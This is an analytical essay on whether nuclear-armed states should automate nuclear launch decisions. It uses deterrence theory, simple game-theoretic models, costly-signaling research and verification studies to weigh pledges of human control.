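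Imperfect warning systems make rival states more afraid of attack. They can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A frightened state will demand less evidence before it reacts. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to demand less evidence too. Schelling calculates that if the two sides are alike and both prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, they would be better off with no warning systems.

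A government that automates its launch decision has to decide in advance how much evidence of an attack is enough to justify a launch. Schelling saw that rivals would struggle to enforce an agreement on such thresholds, because neither can observe how the other will judge evidence in an emergency. He suggested improving warning equipment instead, and thought a richer state might even pay for its enemy's system.

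Schelling and Morton Halperin built a theory of arms control on this shared danger in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) quotes their premise that the superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". Enemies who distrust each other still share an interest in escaping that trap, so they can cooperate on some military matters while competing on the rest.

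Schelling's essay from the same period, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), discussed forces designed to wait out a crisis and react slowly. He thought building them "may not be a bad policy to follow unilaterally", but that it would be more worthwhile if the enemy did the same. A state that sees its enemy preparing a sudden strike is more tempted to build a fast-reacting force. Schelling therefore called slow reaction "to some extent" a conditional policy, which puts him between the two positions.

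He also saw promise in reciprocal unilateral measures, like those Bush and Gorbachev later took in 1991. These measures work best when the limit is simple and absolute, because both sides must recognize it without having negotiated the details. "No machine launches a nuclear weapon" is such a limit, unlike a promise about undefined "critical actions".

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that the strongest force behind it is how much a state would lose if it cooperated and its rival did not. A state that could be destroyed in one blow has to act on suspicion, but one that could bear the loss can wait to see what its rival does and then respond.

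A state may automate to coerce its rivals as well as to defend itself. In 1961 Schelling advised President Kennedy that any nuclear use over Berlin should be part of "a war of nerve", chosen for the risk it conveyed. Gavin points out that this advice fits badly with Schelling's work on stability. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent may value a machine because persuasion cannot stop it from launching. An article in War on the Rocks warns that automated systems could support efforts to overturn the status quo as well as guarantee retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports experiments that found some evidence, even among policymakers, that automated launch makes nuclear threats more credible or effective. The state making the threat may be worse off later, for example if its target spends more on weapons.

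### Whether submarines remove the need

Missile submarines reduce what Jervis calls the cost of being exploited. He notes that land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each side has to worry about how many the other has. Submarine missiles are poor weapons against hidden submarines, so if both sides rely on them, one can build more without reducing the other's ability to retaliate. A force that would survive an attack also has little need to fire within minutes, which is why O'Brien sees American submarines as an answer to the dead hand.

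This also weakens a reason Lowther and McGiffin added in 2024, that the Chinese, Russian and North Korean arsenals are growing. More enemy warheads do not make a submarine at sea easier to find. Jervis acknowledges that leaders may still treat numbers as a sign of strength, but argues that the advantage of having more weapons largely disappears if the side with fewer convinces the other that it doesn't care about the difference.

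If an attack killed the president and every successor, or destroyed the means of reaching the fleet, the crews of surviving submarines might wait indefinitely for an order. British prime ministers deal with this by writing a sealed "letter of last resort", which tells each submarine commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. O'Brien suggests that the United States could copy the practice. The practice delegates authority to people, as Soviet leaders probably did with Perimeter, instead of relying on a machine's judgment.

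Submarines must also stay hard to find. Jervis thought a state wanting to reassure its rival could give up research on hunting missile submarines, but saw that it might need the same research to protect its own submarines. If AI or better sensors made submarines much easier to track, the argument for fast retaliation would be stronger.

For now, submarines remove most of the military need for the United States, Britain and France to automate nuclear command and control. Russia also has submarines, along with mobile missiles on land. Submarines help India much less because its fleet is small, and Pakistan and North Korea have no comparable force.

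### A model of the choice

A simple model shows how accident risk and a rival's behavior combine. Two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or automate nuclear launch. A state that automates gains a benefit *b₁* if its rival restrains and *b₂* if the rival automates too. It also bears a cost *k*, the risk of an accident to itself, and imposes a cost *e* on its rival. Measured against mutual restraint, which counts as 0, a state receives:

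- *b₁ − k* if only it automates
- *b₂ − k − e* if both automate
- *−e* if only its rival automates

A state suffers *e* whenever its rival automates, whether or not it automates too, so *e* does not affect its choice in a single round. It only has to compare the benefit of automating with *k*. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Both *k* and *e* are 4.

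| | *b₁*, *b₂* | Both restrain | Only this state automates | Both automate | Only the rival automates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional restraint** | 1, 3 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| **Restraint that depends on belief** | 2, 6 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 5, 6 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

With benefits of 1 and 3, the state does worse by automating whatever its rival does. If the rival restrains itself, the state loses 3 by automating and nothing by restraining itself. If the rival automates, the state loses 5 by automating and 4 by restraining itself. This case best fits the United States, Britain and France, because their submarines keep both benefits small. A state that restrains itself either way is still better off by 4 if its rival does the same, which explains why the United States could ask Russia and China for matching statements without making its own pledge conditional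 on them.

If the benefit of automating is 2 (*b₁*) when the rival restrains and 6 (*b₂*) when it automates, the state wants to do whatever its rival does. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. The expected benefit of automating is 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*), and the state should restrain when this is no more than 4 (*k*), which requires *p* to be at least one half. In general, the threshold for *p* is (*b₂* − *k*)/(*b₂* − *b₁*). If the benefit of matching an automated rival rose from 6 to 8, the threshold would rise to two-thirds.

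Jervis describes the same problem with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. The hunters eat best if they all hunt the stag, but each will chase a rabbit if he doubts the others. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, and two governments that prefer restraint can end up automating out of mistrust. India and Pakistan are the most likely examples. Both have endorsed human control and neither seems to want automation for its own sake, but they are close together, and Pakistan's leaders have already faced a decision they had only seconds to make.

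If Lowther and McGiffin were right about warning time, their argument would give the United States a reason to abandon unconditional restraint. But they worry mainly about fast missiles, which a Russian promise to keep people in charge would leave in place. A rival's automated *retaliation* does not in itself shorten anyone's warning time. A government that accepts their argument would therefore need limits on the weapons as well as a pledge on human control.

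With benefits of 5 and 6, each state does better by automating whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint (0) to mutual automation (−2). This prisoner's dilemma fits two states that each fear losing their leadership in a sudden strike so much that they would automate even against a cautious rival. North Korea's 2022 law suggests that its government may have such a fear, whether it relies on officers or machines. But the United States does not share this vulnerability, so a US threat to automate in return would be hard to believe and would do little to restrain Kim Jong Un.

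Coercion can produce another pattern, because automated threats might work best against a rival that has no such system. In that case, *b₁* would be larger than *b₂*. If the benefits were 6 and 2, a state would automate only when it expected its rival not to, so a rival's pledge of restraint would make automation more attractive. Jervis calls this "Chicken".

A state can also move from one case to another. Suppose better AI cut the accident cost from 4 to 2 for the state with benefits of 1 and 3. It would then restrain itself only if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. If the cost fell to 0.5 and its rival were in the same position, the two would face a prisoner's dilemma. Officials would act the same way if they only believed the system had become safer. A pledge that matches a government's interests today may therefore conflict with them later.

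How much a state's restraint depends on its rivals also varies with what it would automate. Software that filters warnings is less dangerous than software that launches missiles, because a person may still catch its errors. It may also be more useful in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to nuclear command and control to process information faster. There is no public sign of a similar race to automate launch. States with secure forces can probably keep a promise not to automate launch whatever their rivals do, but a promise that also covers warning and assessment is more likely to depend on rivals.

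The Arms Control Association also recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. In the model, this would lower the benefit of automating, and a state whose forces can survive an attack could do it alone.

### Restraint over many years

Two states in a prisoner's dilemma can still avoid automation if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each holds back until the other automates, then automates permanently. The discount factor, *δ*, is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, from 0 to 1.

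A government that keeps restraining receives 0 every year. If it cheats and its rival finds out within the year, it gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later year. In today's terms, that is worth

1 − 2*δ* − 2*δ*² − 2*δ*³ − … = 1 − 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

A state gains nothing by cheating if this total is zero or less. That requires 1 − *δ* ≤ 2*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/3. The rival's threat to automate is believable because, once the other state has automated, the rival would lose 2 by automating too and 4 by continuing to hold back.

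Most governments could meet that condition in peacetime, but it assumes quick discovery. If cheating stays hidden for *L* years, the cheater gains 1 in each of those years before the losses begin. Restraint then holds only if

1 − *δᴸ* ≤ 2*δᴸ*, or *δᴸ* ≥ 1/3.

A government with a discount factor of 0.9 would not cheat if it could hide the cheating for ten years, but it would if it could hide it for eleven. With a discount factor of 0.8, five years of secrecy would be enough for it to cheat.

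Secrecy is less useful for a dead hand than for other kinds of automation, because a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. This is why Lowther and McGiffin would have the president tell the enemy when their proposed system was on automatic. A government that wants only faster warning or targeting has no such reason to tell anyone. A government could also build an automatic mode in secret and reveal it in a crisis, when its rival would have little time to respond.

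A crisis also weakens restraint because leaders who expect war within days have little interest in payoffs years away, so their discount factor may fall close to zero. If each state threatens to automate permanently once the other cheats, one mistaken accusation would leave both worse off forever. A more forgiving rule, under which a state returned to human control if its rival did, would limit the damage but deter cheating less.

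### Nine states and one refusal

In their 2019 article, Lowther and McGiffin argue that arms control becomes "untenable" if a single nuclear power, such as China, refuses to take part. They were writing about first-strike weapons. One state's refusal to commit to human control of nuclear command matters only to states whose own restraint depends on what others do, and only if they have reason to fear the state that refuses.

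Extending the model shows this. Let *s* be the share of the nuclear threat facing a state that comes from rivals with automated launch. Suppose that, for a state with benefits of 2 and 6, the benefit of automating rises with *s* as 2 + 4*s*. The state then automates only when *s* is above one half. One rival's refusal is enough to change the state's choice if that rival accounts for more than half of the threat.

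North Korea probably does not account for half of the threat to any other nuclear-armed state, so its refusal alone should not lead others to refuse. India accounts for nearly all of the threat to Pakistan, so Pakistan would have a strong reason to follow India. The reverse is less certain, because India also has to plan for China.

A refusal by one of the largest powers could have much wider effects. If the United States automated in response to Russia, China might follow the United States, India might follow China, and Pakistan might follow India. This chain would continue only as long as each state's restraint depended on what its rivals did. If American submarines make automation a bad choice for the United States whatever Russia does, the United States would not follow Russia, and the chain would end there. The other countries, including some that regard American forces as a threat,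 would then benefit from the security of those forces.

Schelling concluded that danger from third parties reduces two rivals' incentive to relax their alert systems, but that the two can still gain by relaxing them together. Two armed watchmen in a dark building are safer if both become slower to shoot, even though there may be a burglar inside. By the same reasoning, India and Pakistan could benefit from a joint commitment that did not include China.

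Two states can sustain restraint by each threatening to automate nuclear command and control if the other does, but this threat works badly among the nine nuclear-armed states. A government that automated to punish one state's refusal would also endanger the states that had kept their word. North Korea's refusal now gives the others little reason to change anything, but it would end restraint everywhere if all nine had agreed to automate as soon as any one of them did.

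## Why a rival would believe a declaration

Some governments will keep people in charge of nuclear launch only if they expect their rivals to do the same. A rival's pledge helps only if it changes that expectation, which is difficult because a government that plans to automate can make the same pledge as one that doesn't.

Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. A costly signal is an act with drawbacks that a government would accept if it had the intentions it claims, but usually not if it were bluffing.

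### When bluffing pays

People can believe a statement of intent that nothing enforces when nobody gains by lying. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road will tell the truth about which side they mean to take, because both want to avoid a collision. A pledge to keep nuclear command under human control is harder to believe if a state that plans to automate would benefit from its rival holding back.

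In the two-state model of automation, a state that automates gains *b₁ − b₂ + e* if it fools its rival into not automating. Here *b₁* is the state's benefit from automating when its rival does not, *b₂* is its benefit when both automate, and *e* is the harm it avoids from the rival's system.

When *e* is 4 and the benefits are 2 and 6, that gain is zero. The state has no reason to hide its plans, so its rival could believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the benefits are 5 and 6, the gain is 3. For a state that wants to use an automated threat against a rival without one, the benefits are 6 and 2 and the gain is 8. All three states would make the same declaration, so the rival cannot tell from it which one it faces.

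### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make their words more believable. They can tie their hands, so that breaking a commitment hurts them later, usually because people at home punish them. Or they can sink costs by spending something now that they cannot get back, for example by mobilizing troops.

Fearon was mainly concerned with threats. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal when each side is responding as well as it can to the other. He also found that tying hands serves leaders better on average than the other kind but carries a greater risk of war. A promise of human control carries a different risk, because a government that had tied its hands would have to keep people in charge even if it came to believe that only a machine could respond in time.

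Most real measures both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilizing troops does both because it costs money and improves the chance of winning. Once he included both effects in his model, bluffing became possible again. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added "installment costs", which a state will incur in the future whatever happens, and "reducible costs", which it incurs now but can offset later by doing what it said.

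These ideas apply to human control as follows:

| Measure | Cost to a state that keeps its word | Extra cost to a state that plans to automate | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statute banning automated launch** | Lost flexibility | Repealing the law openly or breaking it | Tied hands |
| **Published fail-safe procedure** | Lost secrecy | Exposure if officers or legislators notice a departure | Tied hands, more loosely |
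| **Launch hardware that needs a human action** | Building and upkeep | Rebuilding the hardware | Sunk and installment costs, and a penalty for reversal |
| **Spending on longer decision time** | Possibly very high | Paying for time it does not plan to use | Sunk costs, partly reducible |

A statute constrains a government only if it forbids something and somebody can enforce it. The 2024 US provision, under which AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards, barely constrains the government. A law passed by a parliament that never opposes its leader does not constrain that leader at all.

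Under a fail-safe procedure, a launch proceeds only if people complete every required step. Publishing the procedure gives officers and legislators a standard to hold the government to, but too much detail could help an attacker find the step to disrupt. *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this kind of tension between transparency and security as a drawback of signaling about AI.

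Hardware can make a declaration more believable than a published rule can. If a missile's circuits close only when a person turns a key, and no computer can turn it, a state that wanted to break its promise and automate launches would have to rebuild equipment across its force. It would pay for this on top of what it spent to build the original hardware.

Sturdier command posts, backup radars or hard-to-find missiles give leaders more time to decide. Spending on them resembles Quek's reducible costs, because the extra minutes are worth most to a government that leaves the decision to people. But a rival could read that spending as preparation for war. Quek quotes Carl Spaatz, a former US Air Force chief of staff, who thought Soviet civilian shelters would be an important sign of Moscow's intentions, since a state with shelters would lose less by fighting.

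Quek also tested how large a cost has to be to make a threat more credible. He told 1,707 American adults that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. Each participant read about one of the four mechanisms, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a cost of 2 added no credibility, while a cost of 10 added a good deal. Reducible costs added credibility even when they were low.

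The participants were ordinary Americans judging threats between unnamed countries, so the result only suggests how nuclear commands would react. Some evidence indicates that politicians read these signals too. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran an experiment on members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's mechanisms changed their judgments of a leader's resolve. If the same holds for promises of restraint, a token sum will persuade nobody unless keeping people in charge is the only way for the government to recover its value.

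### How much a pledge should change a rival's mind

Suppose a government's analysts think there is a 40% chance that a rival is restrained, meaning that it intends to keep people in charge, and a 90% chance that a restrained state would pledge to do so. How much they learn from a pledge depends on how often an unrestrained state would make the same one.

If the pledge is cheap, that might be 80% of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 are restrained and 36 of those pledge, while 60 are unrestrained and 48 of those pledge. Only 36 of the 84 pledges are honest, so the analysts' belief rises from 40% to about 43%:

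0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

If the pledge is burdensome enough that an unrestrained state would make it only 20% of the time, 12 of the 60 unrestrained rivals pledge. Together with the 36 honest pledges, that makes 48, so confidence that a pledge is honest rises to 75%.

Suppose a cautious government will hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same, and it currently puts that likelihood at 40%. A pledge that 90% of restrained states would make can raise the estimate to 50% only if no more than 60% of unrestrained states would also make it. The government should therefore ignore a pledge that unrestrained states can easily make, but one that is hard for them to make could change its policy.

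A costly pledge may not convince a rival that is already deeply distrustful. If the analysts' belief had started at 10%, the same pledge would have raised it only to 33%. The expense also deters some restrained states. If only half of them were willing to make the pledge, it would raise belief from 40% to 62.5%, and if only 30% were willing, to 50%.

Repeating a pledge adds less credibility than it seems to. A government that was bluffing the first time will probably repeat the bluff, so the analysts learn almost nothing new from its fourth pledge. If each pledge were independent evidence, four that were easy to make would together raise the analysts' belief in the declaration to just over one half. A repetition is more informative when it comes from a new government that had reason to drop the policy.

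### Small steps and reassurance

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought rivals could gradually come to believe each other. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a meeting of Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, that the great powers' systems were "geared toward response". Each military move provoked another, and he hoped that conciliatory moves could be reciprocated in the same way.

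Charles Osgood's 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, described a method called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a bargain, and invites the other side to respond in its own way. The next step is larger if the other side reciprocates, but the steps stay small if it takes advantage. No step may weaken the state's ability to retaliate. The American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range weapons in 1991 followed a similar pattern, and Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* more recently proposed GRIT for the war in Ukraine.

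A government could try to convince a rival that humans control its nuclear weapons by taking a series of steps, each harder to fake than the one before. It might begin by publishing a fail-safe procedure, then invite foreign officers to an exercise in which people check a simulated warning, and later install hardware that blocks automated launch.

Suppose restrained states take each of three steps 90% of the time, while unrestrained states take the first 70% of the time, the second 50% and the third 30%, where each rate counts only states that took the earlier steps. A rival that initially saw a 40% chance that the state was restrained would raise its estimate to 46% after the first step, 61% after the second and 82% after the third. But a bluffing government can take the easy early steps and stop when they become burdensome, so nobody should make a large concession in return for the first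 one.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A step therefore reassures a rival if a trustworthy state would take it but an untrustworthy one would find it too risky.

With the payoffs from the automation model, whether this works depends on how much a bluffing state would gain. A state that would restrain itself in any case gains 4 if its rival does too, so it would accept a loss of up to 4 to take a step that was certain to persuade the rival. A bluffing state in the prisoner's dilemma gains only 3, so it would refuse a step that meant a loss of 3.5, and the rival could tell the two apart. But a state that wants to coerce its rival gains 8 from a successful bluff, so it would take that step too.

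Raising the cost of the step for both states doesn't help, because the honest state won't take it once the cost reaches 4. The extra cost has to fall only on a state that automates. If the step were hardware that cost 3.5 to install and another 5 to undo, the coercive state would spend 8.5 to gain 8, while the honest state would still spend only 3.5. This is the strongest argument for hardware over a larger defense budget or a more solemn speech, provided the rival can see that the hardware is there.

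Some scholars doubt that reassurance works at all, because states must assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. The results are encouraging about how people respond to risky cooperation, although the participants were not risking their country's survival.

### The price of a broken promise

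A promise constrains a leader only if someone will punish the leader for breaking it. Political scientists call punishment at home "audience costs". *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence for them, using survey experiments about leaders who made threats and then backed down.

A pledge of human control is a promise not to do something, so it is more like a promise to stay out of a war than a threat to enter one. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both kinds of commitment in *Backing Out or Backing In?*. In 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online and asked them about a president's response to one country invading another. The president either said the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops, and then either sent troops or did not. Some participants also learned that the president had changed course because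 of new information and that military experts agreed. Participants then rated how the president had handled the situation.

| Final outcome | Approval if the president kept his word | If he broke it | If he broke it citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Troops sent** | 53% | 41% | 51% |
| **Troops not sent** | 51% | 29% | 65% |

A president who broke a promise to stay out lost 12 points of approval, compared with 22 for one who failed to carry out a threat. Citing new information reduced the loss for breaking the promise to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

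This is a problem for anyone relying on voters to enforce human control. A government that decided to automate would almost certainly point to new information, such as a faster enemy missile, and find some experts to agree. Levy and colleagues suspect that participants took "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". A pledge that says "at all times", as Britain's does, might be harder to escape, but they did not test such wording. Their sample was also young, with 86% under 44, and the scenario did not involve nuclear weapons.

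People outside the United States also think less of a leader who backs down from a threat. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports a repeat of an earlier American experiment on threats, with 14,183 participants in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Backing down lowered approval by an average of 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, about half the drop of 1.36 in the original study. The drop ranged from 0.29 in India to 0.91 in Germany. All seven countries are democracies, so we cannot tell from these results whether Chinese or Russian leaders would lose a similar amount of approval.

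Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, think the experiments exaggerate audience costs. They looked for these costs in real crises since 1945, including the Suez and Cuban missile crises, and found hardly any. Leaders usually left themselves room to retreat, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier speech. They found that authoritarian governments facing a democracy's threats did not see audience costs the way the theory assumes.

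Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that leaders who fear punishment will avoid promises they might break, so historians will find few cases of punishment even though the fear is real. But the point about loopholes applies directly to nuclear pledges, since a government can protect itself by never defining a "critical" action. And if voters dislike the idea of a machine launching nuclear weapons, they may punish a government for building one whether or not it had promised not to, in which case the promise would add little to what the rival could already expect.

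Punishment by foreign governments is even less well documented. As Levy and colleagues note, scholars have written a great deal about whether states believe threats and almost nothing about whether they believe promises. The closest evidence concerns promises not to use nuclear weapons first. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) finds that adversaries believe these promises only when relations are already fairly good or the pledging state has no means of striking first. By that standard, a hostile rival will believe a pledge of human control only if automated launch looks physically impossible.

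Voters and foreign governments can punish a breach only if they know about it, and a software change inside a secret command system may never become public.

### What cheap declarations can still do

A rival may have reasons to expect human control that don't depend on a pledge. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on tied hands, Reiter (2025) argues that states generally avoid tying their hands, and counts letting computers start wars as one way of tying them. Leaders who dislike losing control of a war have a selfish motive for keeping people in charge. A starting belief of 40% in a government's restraint is therefore probably too low for many governments, and a rival that already thinks restraint is likely needs little persuading.

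In those cases, a declaration that is easy to make can still help by giving governments a focal point, Schelling's term for an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. If two states would both rather restrain themselves, a short public sentence gives them the same limit to observe, even if it proves nothing about either side's intentions.

A declaration can also limit automation at home, even if no other country believes it. An officer who thinks a proposed system goes too far can object that it would break the president's commitment, and a legislator can quote the declaration at a hearing, much as they could quote the 2024 provision. Supporters of automation then have to argue for changing a stated policy, which is harder than proposing one where none exists.

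States give up almost nothing by making a declaration, and once declarations are common, a refusal to make one becomes informative. In the example where pledging is easy, 4 of the 40 restrained states stay silent, as do 12 of the 60 unrestrained ones. Silence therefore lowers a rival's belief that a state is restrained from 40% to 25%, whereas a pledge raises it by only three points. But analysts have to allow for other reasons to stay silent, such as Israel's secrecy about its arsenal.

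The main objection is that empty pledges create false confidence. Someone who mistakes a pledge that requires no sacrifice for one that does will be 75% confident when the evidence supports only 43%. Rival intelligence services are unlikely to make this mistake, since their job is to be suspicious, but legislators and the public are more likely to. A member of Congress who read Encode's overstated account of the 2024 provision could easily have concluded that nothing more was needed.

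This is a good reason not to give up anything valuable, such as a stronger bill or a rival's safeguards, in return for a declaration, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to make one. A government that has made no pledge can automate without contradicting itself, which deprives its domestic opponents of an argument. The false confidence is also fairly easy to correct, because anyone can ask which law, procedure or piece of hardware would stop an official who wanted to break the promise.

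## Whether compliance can be checked

Rivals can count missile silos by satellite, but they can observew almost nothing that would show whether a state is keeping a promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to people. A state would break that promise if it let a machine's assessment of an attack become a launch order without a human decision. It could do so through a few lines of software, a sentence in a crew's instructions, or authority that a leader handed over in advance.

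Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellite images cannot show the work because it happens indoors. Inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code actually running on it, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose.

Even a thorough inspection would soon be out of date. Inspectors who approved every line of code in March would not know about an update in April. If the system had a manual and an automatic mode, as Lowther and McGiffin propose, a state could switch it to automatic after the inspection without changing the code. The 1994 promise by the American and Russian presidents to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries had a similar weakness, because crews could restore the targets within minutes.

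Inspectors would also have to prove that no route to launch bypasses the human officers. Finding an officer at one console does not prove this in a system with hundreds of components. Delegated authority is even harder to check. The Soviet "preliminary command" gave officers in a bunker conditional authority to launch, and an outsider who detected that signal could not have told whether people or a machine would act on it.

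### Enough access to catch cheating

A state could in principle solve these problems by letting inspectors see everything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because the access needed to catch cheating can also show an enemy how to attack. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely give, no deal is possible.

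Their model gives an exact condition for deterring cheating. A state that has promised restraint considers building the forbidden system in secret. Trying costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to the state than the punishment it would face if caught. Monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. The deal creates a surplus *S*, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and *δ* is again the discount factor. The state keeps its promise if

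*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its net gain from trying. The figures below are illustrative and use *S* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9.

| Situation | Cost of trying (*k*) | Chance of success (*λ*) | Gain (*G*) | Detection needed (*τ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small gain** | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | None |
| **Moderate gain** | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 11% |
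| **Large gain** | 1 | 0.2 | 40 | 61% |
| **Large gain, expensive to build** | 5 | 0.2 | 40 | 6% |
| **Moderate gain, quick to build** | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 78% |

The model assumes that a finished weapon becomes known, because its owner wants to bargain with it. This assumption fits a dead hand but not software for faster warning or targeting. If a state could hide a finished system and still keep the rewards of the deal, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating for a moderate gain would rise from 11% to 36%.

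Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the security problem is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have revealed how to get past his guards. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

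To confirm that a country's nuclear command system has no automatic launch route, inspectors would need to know where the reserve command posts are, how their crews would learn that the leaders were dead, which links carry the launch order, and how launch crews recognize it as genuine. An enemy planning to destroy the government before it could retaliate would need the same information. Inspections could therefore strengthen the case for automation, since a government that had revealed its command posts would have more reason to fear losing its leaders in a first strike.

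Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a site and report only whether the state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report honestly and to keep out spies. U.S. intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy in the 1990s, so a nuclear-armed state would probably not take that risk with its launch procedures.

### Telling permitted software from forbidden software

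Some technologies are easier to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapon technologies and explains the difference by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need more access, and if the technology is highly integrated, that access reveals more unrelated secrets.

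| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: narrow agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

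Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreements to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute them to the missiles becoming easier to identify. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make a limit on automation easier to check by changing how they build and deploy their equipment.

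Their data set excludes communications and other supporting technologies, so it does not directly cover NC3. The distinction that matters is also different, because a rival would have to tell permitted military software from forbidden military software. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four features, and automated launch does badly on all of them:

- **Physical form:** The same computer can run a warning aid or an automatic launch program.
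- **Development:** Engineers would train and test a warning model in much the same way for either purpose.
- **Deployment:** Both programs would run in the same bunkers and command aircraft.
- **Speed of conversion:** A software update or a switch could turn one into the other.

The equipment between the launch order and the missile has one purpose and is largely separate from other forces. Warning satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces, and the Pentagon's plan to connect NC3 to its other command networks would integrate them further. Launch equipment is therefore closer to nuclear fuel production, where states have accepted narrow but intrusive inspections, while warning and decision support are closer to cyber weapons. A ban on automated launch would be easier to check than the 2022 American and British-French wordings, which also cover the information that reaches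 a leader. However, inspecting launch equipment could teach an enemy more about how to stop a country from retaliating than inspecting a fuel plant does.

Vaynman and Volpe expect the same problems to prevent international controls on military AI. They suggest that states limit behavior instead of capabilities and judge compliance by what a system does. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. A delayed response might be tolerable for drones, but it would be useless against an automated nuclear launch.

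### What each method could reveal

| Method | Status | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National intelligence** | In use | New sites, equipment and tests | Software and secret instructions |
| **Published doctrine** | In use | Who is supposed to decide | Whether practice matches the text |
| **Exchanges on procedures** | Proposed | Where each side says people must act | Anything a government leaves out |
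| **National fail-safe reviews** | US review in 2022; proposed elsewhere | Automation that leaders did not know about | Cheating that leaders have ordered |
| **Observed exercises** | Possible, but no known program | That people can do the work in time | A separate automatic mode |
| **Hardware that needs a human action** | In use; checks by rivals only an idea | That a person must act before launch | Whether a person made the decision |
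| **Whistleblowers** | Occasional; organized programs proposed | Secret orders and intentions | Anything insiders don't know or won't report |
| **Technical attestation of software** | Proposed | That a declared computer runs approved code | Undeclared computers |

Intelligence agencies can look for some signs of automation, such as tests of a command missile like Perimeter's, but they are less likely to learn the rules a system would operate under. Outsiders learned about Perimeter's rules largely from Soviet documents and Colonel Yarynich.

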